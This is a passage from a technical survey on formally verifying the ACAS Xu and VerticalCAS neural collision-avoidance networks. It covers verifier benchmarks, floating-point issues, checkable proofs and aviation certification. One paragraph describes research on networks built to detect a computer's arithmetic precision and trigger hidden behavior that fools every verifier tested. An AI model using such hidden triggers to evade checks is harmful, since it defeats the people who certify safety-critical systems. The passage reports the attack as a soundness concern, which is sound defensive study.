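Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer automate the step from the theorem to the network in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A KeYmaera X proof provides two formulas. One describes a set of states that the aircraft never leave as long as the system issues only permitted advisories, and the other defines which advisories are permitted in each state. The query is a search for a state in that set where the network issues an advisory that isn't permitted. If none exists, the theorem applies to the network too, with no time limit.

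Their program keeps the curved conditions. It first encloses them between straight pieces and uses nnenum to find every part of the input space where the network might violate them. The network is linear within each part, so the solver Z3 can check the original curved condition there without handling ReLUs. This check removes false alarms caused by the straight pieces.

Teuber and colleagues checked eight VerticalCAS networks against an intruder in level flight, with τ between 6 and 40 seconds. In their results, a counterexample region is a linear part of a network in which the network issues a forbidden advisory.

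| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
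| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

For "do not climb", the straight pieces alone gave false counterexamples, and only the exact check completed the proof.

The two "safe" results cover only part of the system's behavior. The analysis excludes COC, which accounted for most of the unsafe advisories in the Reluplex study. A partial search also found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. Nor do the results make the whole system safe, because a different network takes over as soon as the advisory changes. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, for example, the next advisory comes from a network with 49,428 counterexample regions.

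The "unsafe" results use the stricter condition, under which an advisory must be safe to follow forever, so a later advisory could correct some of the violations. Others end in an avoidable NMAC. In one, the ownship has been told to climb, the network reverses this to a descent, and the NMAC follows six seconds later.

Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis had proved VerticalCAS safe against a level intruder. That proof is compatible with failures in the region check, even for identical networks, because forward reachability considers only states that the networks' own advisories could lead to. The region check covers every state in the proved set, so a network can fail it in a state that its earlier advisories would always have prevented.

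Genin's *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* reduces the number of states to check by considering only those where the choice of action determines future safety, and demonstrates this on a simplified vertical system.

### What the regions assume

The regions are proved safe only for an intruder that holds a constant speed and direction, horizontally and vertically. In the climb example, an intruder 50 ft above the ownship and ten seconds away is inside the safe region with 61 ft to spare. If it starts climbing at 1,000 ft per minute, after ten seconds it will be about 217 ft above the ownship's starting altitude, almost level with an ownship that has gained the minimum 211 ft. The theorem does not cover this case, even if the network issues only permitted advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS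 X* (2021) models encounters as games, in which the intruder can choose its own moves.

The model also assumes perfect sensors and an ownship that never turns. Applying the method to the 45 networks would require new regions that account for turns, including two curved horizontal paths if the intruder can also turn.

Jeannin and colleagues also suggest using the regions in flight, to check each advisory just before the system issues it and substitute a provably safe one where necessary. Unlike the safety nets built from the table, this check would not reproduce the table's mistakes, and it would need only a few formulas instead of a stored list of exceptions. It would still need a rule for states in which no advisory passes.

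## How representative the benchmark is

A verifier that solves every ACAS Xu instance may still fail on other kinds of networks. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that developers usually test a verifier on a few benchmarks, often ones created for that purpose. The ACAS Xu benchmark began this way, when Katz and colleagues wrote its ten properties to test Reluplex.

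### The same solvers on other problems

The 2026 competition ran the same solvers on 24 main-track sets. The table shows the percentage of instances that six of these solvers each solved on seven of the sets, based on results from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the solver did not enter or solved nothing.

| Set | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
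| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 95 | 95 | 90 | 76 | 33 | 52 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 6 | 275 | 100 | 100 | 10 | – | – | 11 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 89 | 83 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80 | 79 | 60 | 69 | – | 53 |
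| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 89 | 89 | 55 | 68 | – | 45 |

The ACAS Xu ranking is a fair guide to the overall ranking. Across all 13 solvers, the two have a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders. Some of this agreement arises because teams that do well on ACAS Xu also enter more benchmark sets, and a skipped set counts as zero.

ACAS Xu is much worse at separating the good solvers from one another. PyRAT tied for first place on ACAS Xu, but on TinyImageNet it solved 110 instances and Vibecheck solved 178. CORA came just ahead of NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu. On CIFAR-100, which CORA's developers list among the sets they entered, CORA solved none of the 200 instances and NeuralSAT solved 137.

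### How much the five inputs explain

Splitting the inputs works on ACAS Xu because there are only five of them. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, offer a way to measure this advantage. They take the margin between the correct label's score and its closest rival's, and compute how fast the margin changes with each input. If these rates are g₁, g₂ and so on, the *effective dimension* is roughly

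(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

averaged over sample points. If only one input matters, the result is 1. If all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network matter equally, it is 5, the highest value such a network can reach. In an older image set called oval21, seven instances had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five solvers tested could prove any one of them.

Troxell and colleagues also found that when the effective dimension was small, the share of undecided ReLUs had little effect on how often solvers timed out. They did not include ACAS Xu, but the finding suggests that its instances lack a major source of difficulty.

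A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify, though. The cGAN networks also have five inputs, but the largest has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. CORA proved 137 of the 139 true ACAS Xu instances and none of the cGAN ones.

PyRAT's results on LSNC-ReLU are more surprising because the network is tiny. It combines a drone's controller, a model of the drone's motion and a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity similar to energy. If this quantity always falls, the drone settles into a stable state. PyRAT found 8 of the 12 violations but proved none of the 68 instances where the property holds. The time limit averaged less than 30 seconds per instance, compared with 116 for ACAS Xu, which may explain some of the failures. But PyRAT needs only a few seconds for most ACAS Xu proofs, so the shorter limit is unlikely to explain all of them.

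The small number of inputs is still realistic for control problems. Six of the 24 main-track sets contain only networks with six or fewer inputs. LinearizeNN reduces a camera-based controller to a four-input problem by attaching an image generator to it. The inputs are the aircraft's position and heading error on the taxiway and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine solvers settled all 60 instances. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

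### One network layout

All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same architecture of six fully connected layers with 50 ReLUs each, so results on them don't show how well a verifier handles convolutional layers, attention or other activation functions. König and colleagues tested verifiers on 79 image classifiers with varied designs and found that most verifiers supported only ReLU networks. No verifier was best on every instance, and some pairs of verifiers each solved many instances that the other could not.

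A solver can support a narrow range of networks. nnenum proved every true ACAS Xu instance in 2026 but could not process six of Troxell and colleagues' nine families of test networks. Two of the six use attention, but three are ReLU networks that only arrange their operations differently.

A more varied set is easy to generate. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses a program called GDVB to make 38 networks from a single digit classifier by changing features such as the number and width of the layers. Comparing these networks can show which feature slows a solver down. The ACAS Xu networks cannot be used this way because they all have the same layout. Their uniformity is still useful, because when one network takes much longer than another on the same property, the cause must lie in the weights.

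### Familiarity with the instances

The competition has used the same 186 instances since 2021. Kaulen and colleagues report that teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, but teams already know the ACAS Xu instances. König and colleagues argue that results from tuned tools reflect a developer's view, whereas most users run a verifier with its default settings.

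NeuralSAT's untuned result suggests that tuning explains little of the high scores, but scores fall on unfamiliar variants. On a new set called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", CORA solved 64% of the instances, down from 99% on the originals, and PyRAT and Vibecheck also scored lower. These variants may be harder than the originals, so the drop doesn't reliably measure the effect of tuning.

Another new set, "monotonic ACAS Xu", adds less. All 50 of its instances are violated, so a solver could get full marks without being able to prove that any property holds. Four solvers found every violation.

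The original set is solved, but it isn't trivial. SuperSimple, a solver that never splits a problem into cases, is partly meant to identify sets that have become too easy. It solved 99% of a malware-classification set but only 49% of ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is therefore still useful for distinguishing solvers that split cases well from those that don't, though no longer for ranking the best ones.

### Properties with a physical meaning

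The ten properties cover little of the input space, and several are questionable as safety requirements. These criticisms matter more for judging whether the networks are safe than for comparing solvers. The image benchmarks cover far less of their input spaces. In one competition benchmark, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can change by up to 1/255 of its range, so each tested region covers about one part in 10^6,468 of the input space.

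Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain why researchers settle for local robustness around known images. Most possible combinations of pixels look like noise, and nobody has precisely defined the ones that form realistic pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues consider ACAS Xu the best illustration of the alternative, a property based on what the inputs mean. An engineer can find much more to disagree with in property 3 than in a statement that 3,072 pixel values may each change by 1/255.

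The networks come from an early prototype, and the finished standard uses lookup tables, so even proving every property of the networks would not certify an aircraft. But many of the competition's other benchmarks are simplified too. Its vision transformers have two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. Its object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. The ACAS Xu networks at least are the size their designers intended for the task.

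### Known answers

Most benchmarks don't come with known correct answers, so a false proof can go unnoticed. For example, the designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed nearly all images for which they could find a counterexample. In 2026 the solver ACT returned "holds" for all 200 remaining instances, while no other solver proved more than 123. ACT may be right, but a program that always returned "holds" would have received the same full score.

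On ACAS Xu, a program that answered "true" for every instance would gain 1,390 points for the 139 true instances and lose 7,050 for the 47 violations. Having both kinds of instance makes the set useful for catching broken solvers, and in 2026 it exposed wrong answers from three.

A solver with no penalties on ACAS Xu may still be unsound. NeuralSAT had none there but 86 on safeNLP. SuperSimple also had none on ACAS Xu but received 14 on SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles as networks. SAT ReLU was built from 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known without relying on a verifier.

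The answers for ACAS Xu depend on solvers agreeing with one another, which is weaker evidence than a mathematical argument. Troxell and colleagues build networks whose robustness follows from such an argument, and their tests exposed a bug in a popular verifier. Until its developers fixed it, the verifier mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported false proofs. Several ACAS Xu properties contain such conditions but apparently had not revealed the bug. Ladner and colleagues name a better long-term solution, which is to require every solver to produce a proof that another program can check.

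### Harder versions from ReluSplitter

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen introduced ReluSplitter in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* to make old benchmarks difficult again. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to leave more ReLUs undecided without changing any output.

A small example shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 2 and 6. The ReLU is always active, so a solver can treat its output as exactly z. The following expression also equals z:

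4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)

Both of its ReLUs can now switch between active and inactive. If the solver bounds each one between two lines of slope ½, it can show only that the result lies between z − 1 and z + 1. It must either use this looser bound or split into cases.

The rewritten problem has the same answer as the original, so the known answers for ACAS Xu still apply. NNV solved 95% of the original ACAS Xu set and 48% of the 2026 ReluSplitter set. The published ReluSplitter totals combine ACAS Xu with three image benchmarks, so they do not show how much harder the ACAS Xu instances became.

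Troxell and colleagues object that ReluSplitter changes only one source of difficulty. This limitation is particularly relevant to ACAS Xu because a rewritten network still has five inputs, and their own results suggest that undecided ReLUs matter least when the effective dimension is small.

### Putting the loop inside the query

The set called cersyve addresses a different weakness, the open-loop form of the ten properties. Each of its networks contains a controller, the equations of motion and a *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe. The solver has to show two things for every state in a bounded state space:

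- every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraint;
- from every accepted state, the controller's next step leads to another accepted state.

Together these prove that a system starting in an accepted state stays safe forever. For example, suppose a position x must stay between −1 and 1, and each step changes it to 0.5x + 0.2. A certificate that accepts −0.8 to 0.8 works, because the next position is between −0.2 and 0.6. One that accepts only −0.8 to 0.3 fails, because 0.3 leads to 0.35, which is safe but outside the accepted range.

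The idea behind cersyve is close to the safe regions that researchers proved for vertical advisories, except that a neural network defines the region and an ordinary solver checks it. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, PyRAT and CORA solved 11, and NNV solved five. nnenum proved none of the six instances whose property holds, although its developers do not list cersyve among the benchmarks they prepared for.

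With 12 instances, cersyve is too small to rank solvers reliably, but it shows that a solver can sometimes answer a closed-loop question in a single query. This would be harder for ACAS Xu, because the next advisory comes from a different network and someone would first have to find a certificate that covers all 45 networks.

### Which claims a good score supports

A high ACAS Xu score is good evidence that a solver can bound and split small, fully connected ReLU networks. An engineer with a similar controller could reasonably start with one of the top solvers in the table, but would need to test it on that controller, as PyRAT's results on LSNC-ReLU show.

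A low score on ACAS Xu suggests that a verifier may also struggle with other problems that have few inputs. n2v solved 63% of ACAS Xu and SuperSimple solved 49%, and neither proved any of the true instances in cersyve, which also has few inputs. A low score is a poor guide to performance on image problems, some of which are easy despite their size. For example, n2v solved 96% of a set of indoor-scene classifiers with 5,376 inputs.

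The fall in running times from days to seconds is also specific to networks of this kind. The developer of another 2026 benchmark set ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks of modern image classifiers, and 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, even though the classifiers had been trained in a way designed to make such proofs possible.

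## From a proof about a network to safety in the airspace

A verifier checks mathematical properties of a network. Whether that network would reduce midair collisions also depends on the computer that runs it, the lookup table it approximates, the surrounding traffic, the sensors that supply its inputs, and the pilots and aircraft that carry out its advisories. Each involves assumptions that the verifier does not check.

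### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function that some networks use inside their nodes. It always increases with x over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

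Errors this small matter only when a property holds by a small margin. If a proof shows that COC always scores at least 0.1 worse than some turn, rounding errors of a few millionths cannot make it the best advisory. A yes-or-no result does not show the margin, but engineers can establish one by proving a slightly stricter condition.

Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's operations and change their behavior accordingly. In 32-bit arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the sum rounds back down to 16,777,216, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. A network could use such a difference to trigger hidden behavior. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger, so the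 attack is a bigger concern for someone who buys a network than for someone who trains one.

Some verifiers, including PyRAT, allow for rounding in their own calculations. They reliably bound the network's exact output, but the aircraft's computer produces a rounded one. The alternative is to verify the program that will run on the aircraft. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

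The annual solver competition faces the same difficulty with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues run each counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. If the outputs break the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver still gets full points, but the result does not count against another solver's proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs that can contain bugs. Users can check a counterexample themselves, but they normally have to take a proof on trust. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the solver Marabou that writes out its reasoning for a separate program to check.

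The written proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of weights that combine the remaining constraints into a contradiction. In the small network used earlier to explain Reluplex, one case required x ≥ 0.5 and −x ≥ 0.5. Giving each constraint a weight of 1 and adding them yields 0 ≥ 1, so the certificate for that case is the two weights. The checker only has to multiply and add to confirm the contradiction. It must also check every bound the solver derived along the way, and these bounds make the proofs very long.

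Isac and colleagues shortened the proofs by tracing which derived bounds each contradiction depends on and discarding the others. They tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, allowing five hours and 16 GB of memory per query. According to the 2026 competition results, the property holds in 135 of these 180 queries and is violated in 45. The averages below cover only queries that every version solved.

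| Version | True properties proved | Violations found | Steps per proof | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every derived bound | 82 | 41 | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s |
| Discards unused bounds | 107 | 44 | 59,231 | 300 s | 8.7 s |
| Also looks for bounds it can do without | 104 | 44 | 52,890 | 295 s | 7.8 s |

The first version ran out of memory on 57 queries. The best version still failed to prove 28 true properties, although the leading competition solvers prove each of them in under two minutes. On one query, Marabou either produced a proof that the checker rejected or ran out of memory, and Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability.

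Checkable proofs could matter a great deal in certification, because aviation rules generally require engineers to qualify a software tool if they rely on its output without verifying it, and a small checker would be far easier to qualify than a solver that runs on a graphics processor. However, the experiments used Marabou's own checker, and a check by an independent one would be stronger evidence. Even a checked proof describes the network in exact arithmetic.

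### The network and its table

The simulations behind the ACAS Xu standard tested the lookup tables. Their results don't automatically apply to a network that could give different advisories, so its developers need to either prove that it agrees with the tables or run new simulations.

The ten properties provide neither, and average agreement is a weak substitute because it mostly reflects distant encounters. In the ACAS Xu tables, COC makes up 95% of the advisories beyond 10,000 ft but only 15% within 5,000 ft. The most direct evidence comes from the safety nets, which so far cover only part of ACAS Xu or simplified versions of it.

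### The table and real traffic

Engineers computed the table from assumptions that real traffic may not match, and even a perfect copy of the table is only as good as those assumptions. The ACAS X algorithm description listed by GlobalSpec does not explain how engineers optimised the tables, so a manufacturer can use it to implement them correctly but not to judge whether they are the right tables.

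Engineers guard against a poor model by testing the system on other models. *Encounter models* describe statistically how two aircraft behave when they come close, and engineers can draw as many sample encounters from them as they need. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes several sets of encounters that are generally accepted for evaluating ACAS X. One comes from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States and reflects how air traffic controllers influence both aircraft at once. Another tests a hovering ownship. For the European assessment of ACAS Xa, the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes simulations equivalent to several years of radar data.

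The choice of encounters greatly affects the result. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS, depending on the encounter set. Traffic with many drones may differ from all of these sets, since past radar data contain few drones.

### Sensors, delays and other aircraft

Most proofs about the networks assume that they receive the intruder's exact position. Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that, in flight, transponders report altitude in coarse steps and errors in an intruder's measured direction tend to persist from one reading to the next. Averaging several readings therefore removes less of the error than it would if the errors were independent. At a distance of 12,000 ft, a 5° error in direction puts the intruder's measured position about 1,000 ft from its true position.

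ACAS X handles this uncertainty by averaging each advisory's score over several likely states, which creates a problem for the open-loop proofs. Suppose a verifier has proved that COC never has the lowest, and therefore best, score in a region, but the system cannot tell which of two states in that region it is in.

| Intruder's position | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
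| Slightly to the left | 5 | 20 | 0 | weak right |
| Slightly to the right | 5 | 0 | 20 | weak left |
| Average of the two | 5 | 10 | 10 | COC |

The property holds in both states, yet the system issues COC. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the averaging as well as the network.

An NMAC can also occur with faultless collision avoidance logic if the system detects an intruder late or misses it altogether. Small aircraft without transponders are visible only to radar or cameras, and a camera system may rely on a neural network of its own. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) trained such networks to avoid the errors that create the most collision risk, and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters. In one encounter, the ordinary network's late and patchy detections led to an NMAC, while the risk-trained network detected the intruder early enough to avoid one.

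Delay is easier to quantify. In the head-on example from the first section, with both aircraft flying at 600 ft/s, a strong turn takes just under six seconds to move the ownship 500 ft sideways, so it must begin when the aircraft are about 7,000 ft apart. If the ownship takes five seconds to respond, as the ACAS Xu standard allows, the advisory must come when they are about 13,000 ft apart. A remote pilot's radio link can use up some of those five seconds.

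The intruder may also turn, and it may have its own collision avoidance system. If both aircraft in the head-on example make a strong right turn, each moves about 1,500 ft to its own right in ten seconds, and they pass 3,000 ft apart. If one turns right and the other left, both move to the same side and collide. Equipped aircraft avoid this by exchanging messages about which way they will manoeuvre. No proof about the 45 networks covers two equipped aircraft that both respond, and none covers several intruders at once.

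### The prototype and the standard

The finished ACAS Xu system also differs from the prototype in ways that affect its safety. Christensen and colleagues note that it must detect a head-on intruder at 14 nautical miles, while the networks' inputs only go up to 10. If both aircraft are flying at the standard's maximum speed of 600 knots, those distances give 42 and 30 seconds of warning. The standard also records more about the previous advisory, including how it was coordinated with the other aircraft, while the networks represent it with one of five labels.

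Because of these differences, some of the collisions that Bak and Tran found might disappear with a longer range or newer tables. A proof that the prototype is safe at certain speeds also does not cover a climb and a turn issued together.

### Two tests of safety

Regulators and verification researchers also use different tests. Regulators approve collision avoidance systems largely based on their risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about eight when one aircraft carries it, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.125. A verifier instead checks whether any bad case exists, however unlikely.

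A system can pass either test and fail the other. In an example with invented numbers, an encounter set contains 1,000 encounters that would end in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. The intruder flies straight in 800 of them and manoeuvres in the other 200. The regulator accepts a risk ratio of up to 0.15, and the verifier has to prove that no encounter with a straight-flying intruder ends in an NMAC.

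| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs not prevented, straight intruder | 60 | 0 |
| NMACs not prevented, manoeuvring intruder | 40 | 170 |
| New NMACs caused by the system | 5, all with a straight intruder | 10, all with a manoeuvring intruder |
| Total | 105 | 180 |
| Risk ratio | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| Regulator's test | passes | fails |
| Verifier's test | fails | passes |

System A is the better choice for this traffic, although it sometimes causes a collision. The proof for System B doesn't cover the encounters where the system performs badly.

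The 45 networks resemble System A. Bak and Tran's random encounters at the same altitude imply a risk ratio of about 0.004, but in the tail-chase case the networks themselves caused the collision. The 0.004 is not comparable with the TCAS figure because the encounters were idealised.

Analysts can identify such cases by counting unprevented and newly caused NMACs separately. For System A, these contribute 0.1 and 0.005 to the risk ratio. Some studies use only the total. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxi traffic, uses an assumed risk ratio of 0.005 to represent the effect of ACAS X instead of simulating the system.

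Simulation also has a statistical limit. If a million independent random encounters produce no NMAC, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that regulators cannot certify a network approximation unless someone exhaustively verifies that it is safe. ACAS Xa did not have to meet that standard, since RTCA accepted it in 2018 even though some simulated encounters still ended in NMACs. A stricter test for networks is defensible, because a network can fail in small regions of its input space that nobody examined. But requiring no NMACs at all would rule out every system, including the tables, because some intruders appear too late or manoeuvre too sharply to avoid.

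Two methods lie between these tests. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely ways to reach an NMAC. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses verification to obtain guarantees about the probability of an NMAC for networks derived from VerticalCAS. These guarantees are closer to what a regulator wants, but they depend on the paper's probabilistic model of how the aircraft move.

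### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (level 2). A collision avoidance network would probably be level 1 if it only advised a remote pilot, and level 2 or above if it turned the aircraft automatically.

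The concept paper adds steps for data, training and checking the trained model to the usual development process. Christensen and colleagues single out three of its objectives:

- LM-04 asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on inputs outside its training data.
- LM-10 asks developers to verify the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same verification of the version that runs on the aircraft.

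ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to these objectives because developers can check the network against the table at every grid point. Running this check with the final software on the aircraft's computer also avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic at those points.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3, where people may have no direct part in the operation. It also splits LM-04 into a limit that developers estimate in advance and one they establish by testing the finished model. Christensen and colleagues expect a check of every grid point to satisfy the second, but the usual statistical theory is too loose to give a useful advance limit for large networks.

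The concept papers are preparation for binding rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists one formal proposal on trustworthy AI, from November 2025. A second was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In the conference paper, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and for monitoring after the system enters service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses collision avoidance to show how a developer might begin by defining the system's purpose and operating conditions.

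The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance. It has promoted an alternative called Overarching Properties, in which a developer argues directly that a system is fit for its purpose instead of showing that its development followed a prescribed process. Researchers have worked out how such an argument could apply to neural networks trained with supervised learning.

### The unfinished industry standard

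Developers will also need an industry standard that explains how to meet the regulators' objectives. The American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on one together since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027.

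The first edition will cover models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks fit that description, but the draft covers software only up to level C. Aviation assigns software a level from A to E according to the harm a failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones and C for major ones. Christensen and colleagues say a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would put a collision avoidance network above the draft's limit.

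Aviation practice gives credit for independent protection, so a different design might lower the network's assurance level. The existing safety nets may not qualify, because they do not check the network's output in states where developers have shown that it agrees with the table. A wrong advisory in one of those states, caused by a rounding error or missed by a faulty proof, would reach the aircraft unchecked.

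### The assurance case for ACAS Xu

Gabreau and colleagues applied an early draft of the standard to ACAS Xu in 2022. They used an *assurance case*, an argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. Their case covered the networks and the safety net together, and they wrote it as patterns that other projects could adapt.

The same team sketched an earlier version when it introduced the safety net in 2021. That case has 120 elements, and three of its branches show how the argument works.

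The first branch concerns requirements. The table's decisions define correct behavior, so the networks, the safety net and the switch between them must together reproduce those decisions. The second branch, robustness, is the claim that the developers have identified and dealt with every situation the network handles wrongly. The evidence is the verifier's check of each box in the grid, and the safety net handles the boxes that fail.

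The third branch concerns whether the requirements themselves are right. Authorities have already recognised the standardised tables, but the case includes an objection, called a *defeater*, that agreement with standard data may not be enough because nobody can trace a network's behavior back to its requirements line by line. To address this, the team built a simulator and compared the network-based design with the table-based one over whole encounters.

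This structure makes the weak points easy to find. The second branch depends on Reluplex, whose arithmetic does not guarantee soundness, and the completed proofs cover one pair of speeds at τ = 0. The first and third branches inherit any mistakes in the tables. The case outlines what a developer would need to show and provides evidence for part of it. Gabreau and colleagues warn that they interpreted an unpublished draft and may have to revise the argument to fit the final text.

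*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a later study that applied the draft ED-324/ARP6983 to an "exact implementation" of ACAS Xu, which needs no approximation.

### Has a neural version flown?

The certification literature contains no sign that any regulator has approved a neural ACAS Xu or that one has flown. A company or military programme could have tested one without publishing the results. But the published standard specifies tables, the industry standard for learned components is unfinished, and Christensen and colleagues were still writing of a pathway towards certification in 2026. Even the table-based system was not approved for European airspace as of April 2025, although researchers had evaluated a prototype with flight data from scripted encounters.
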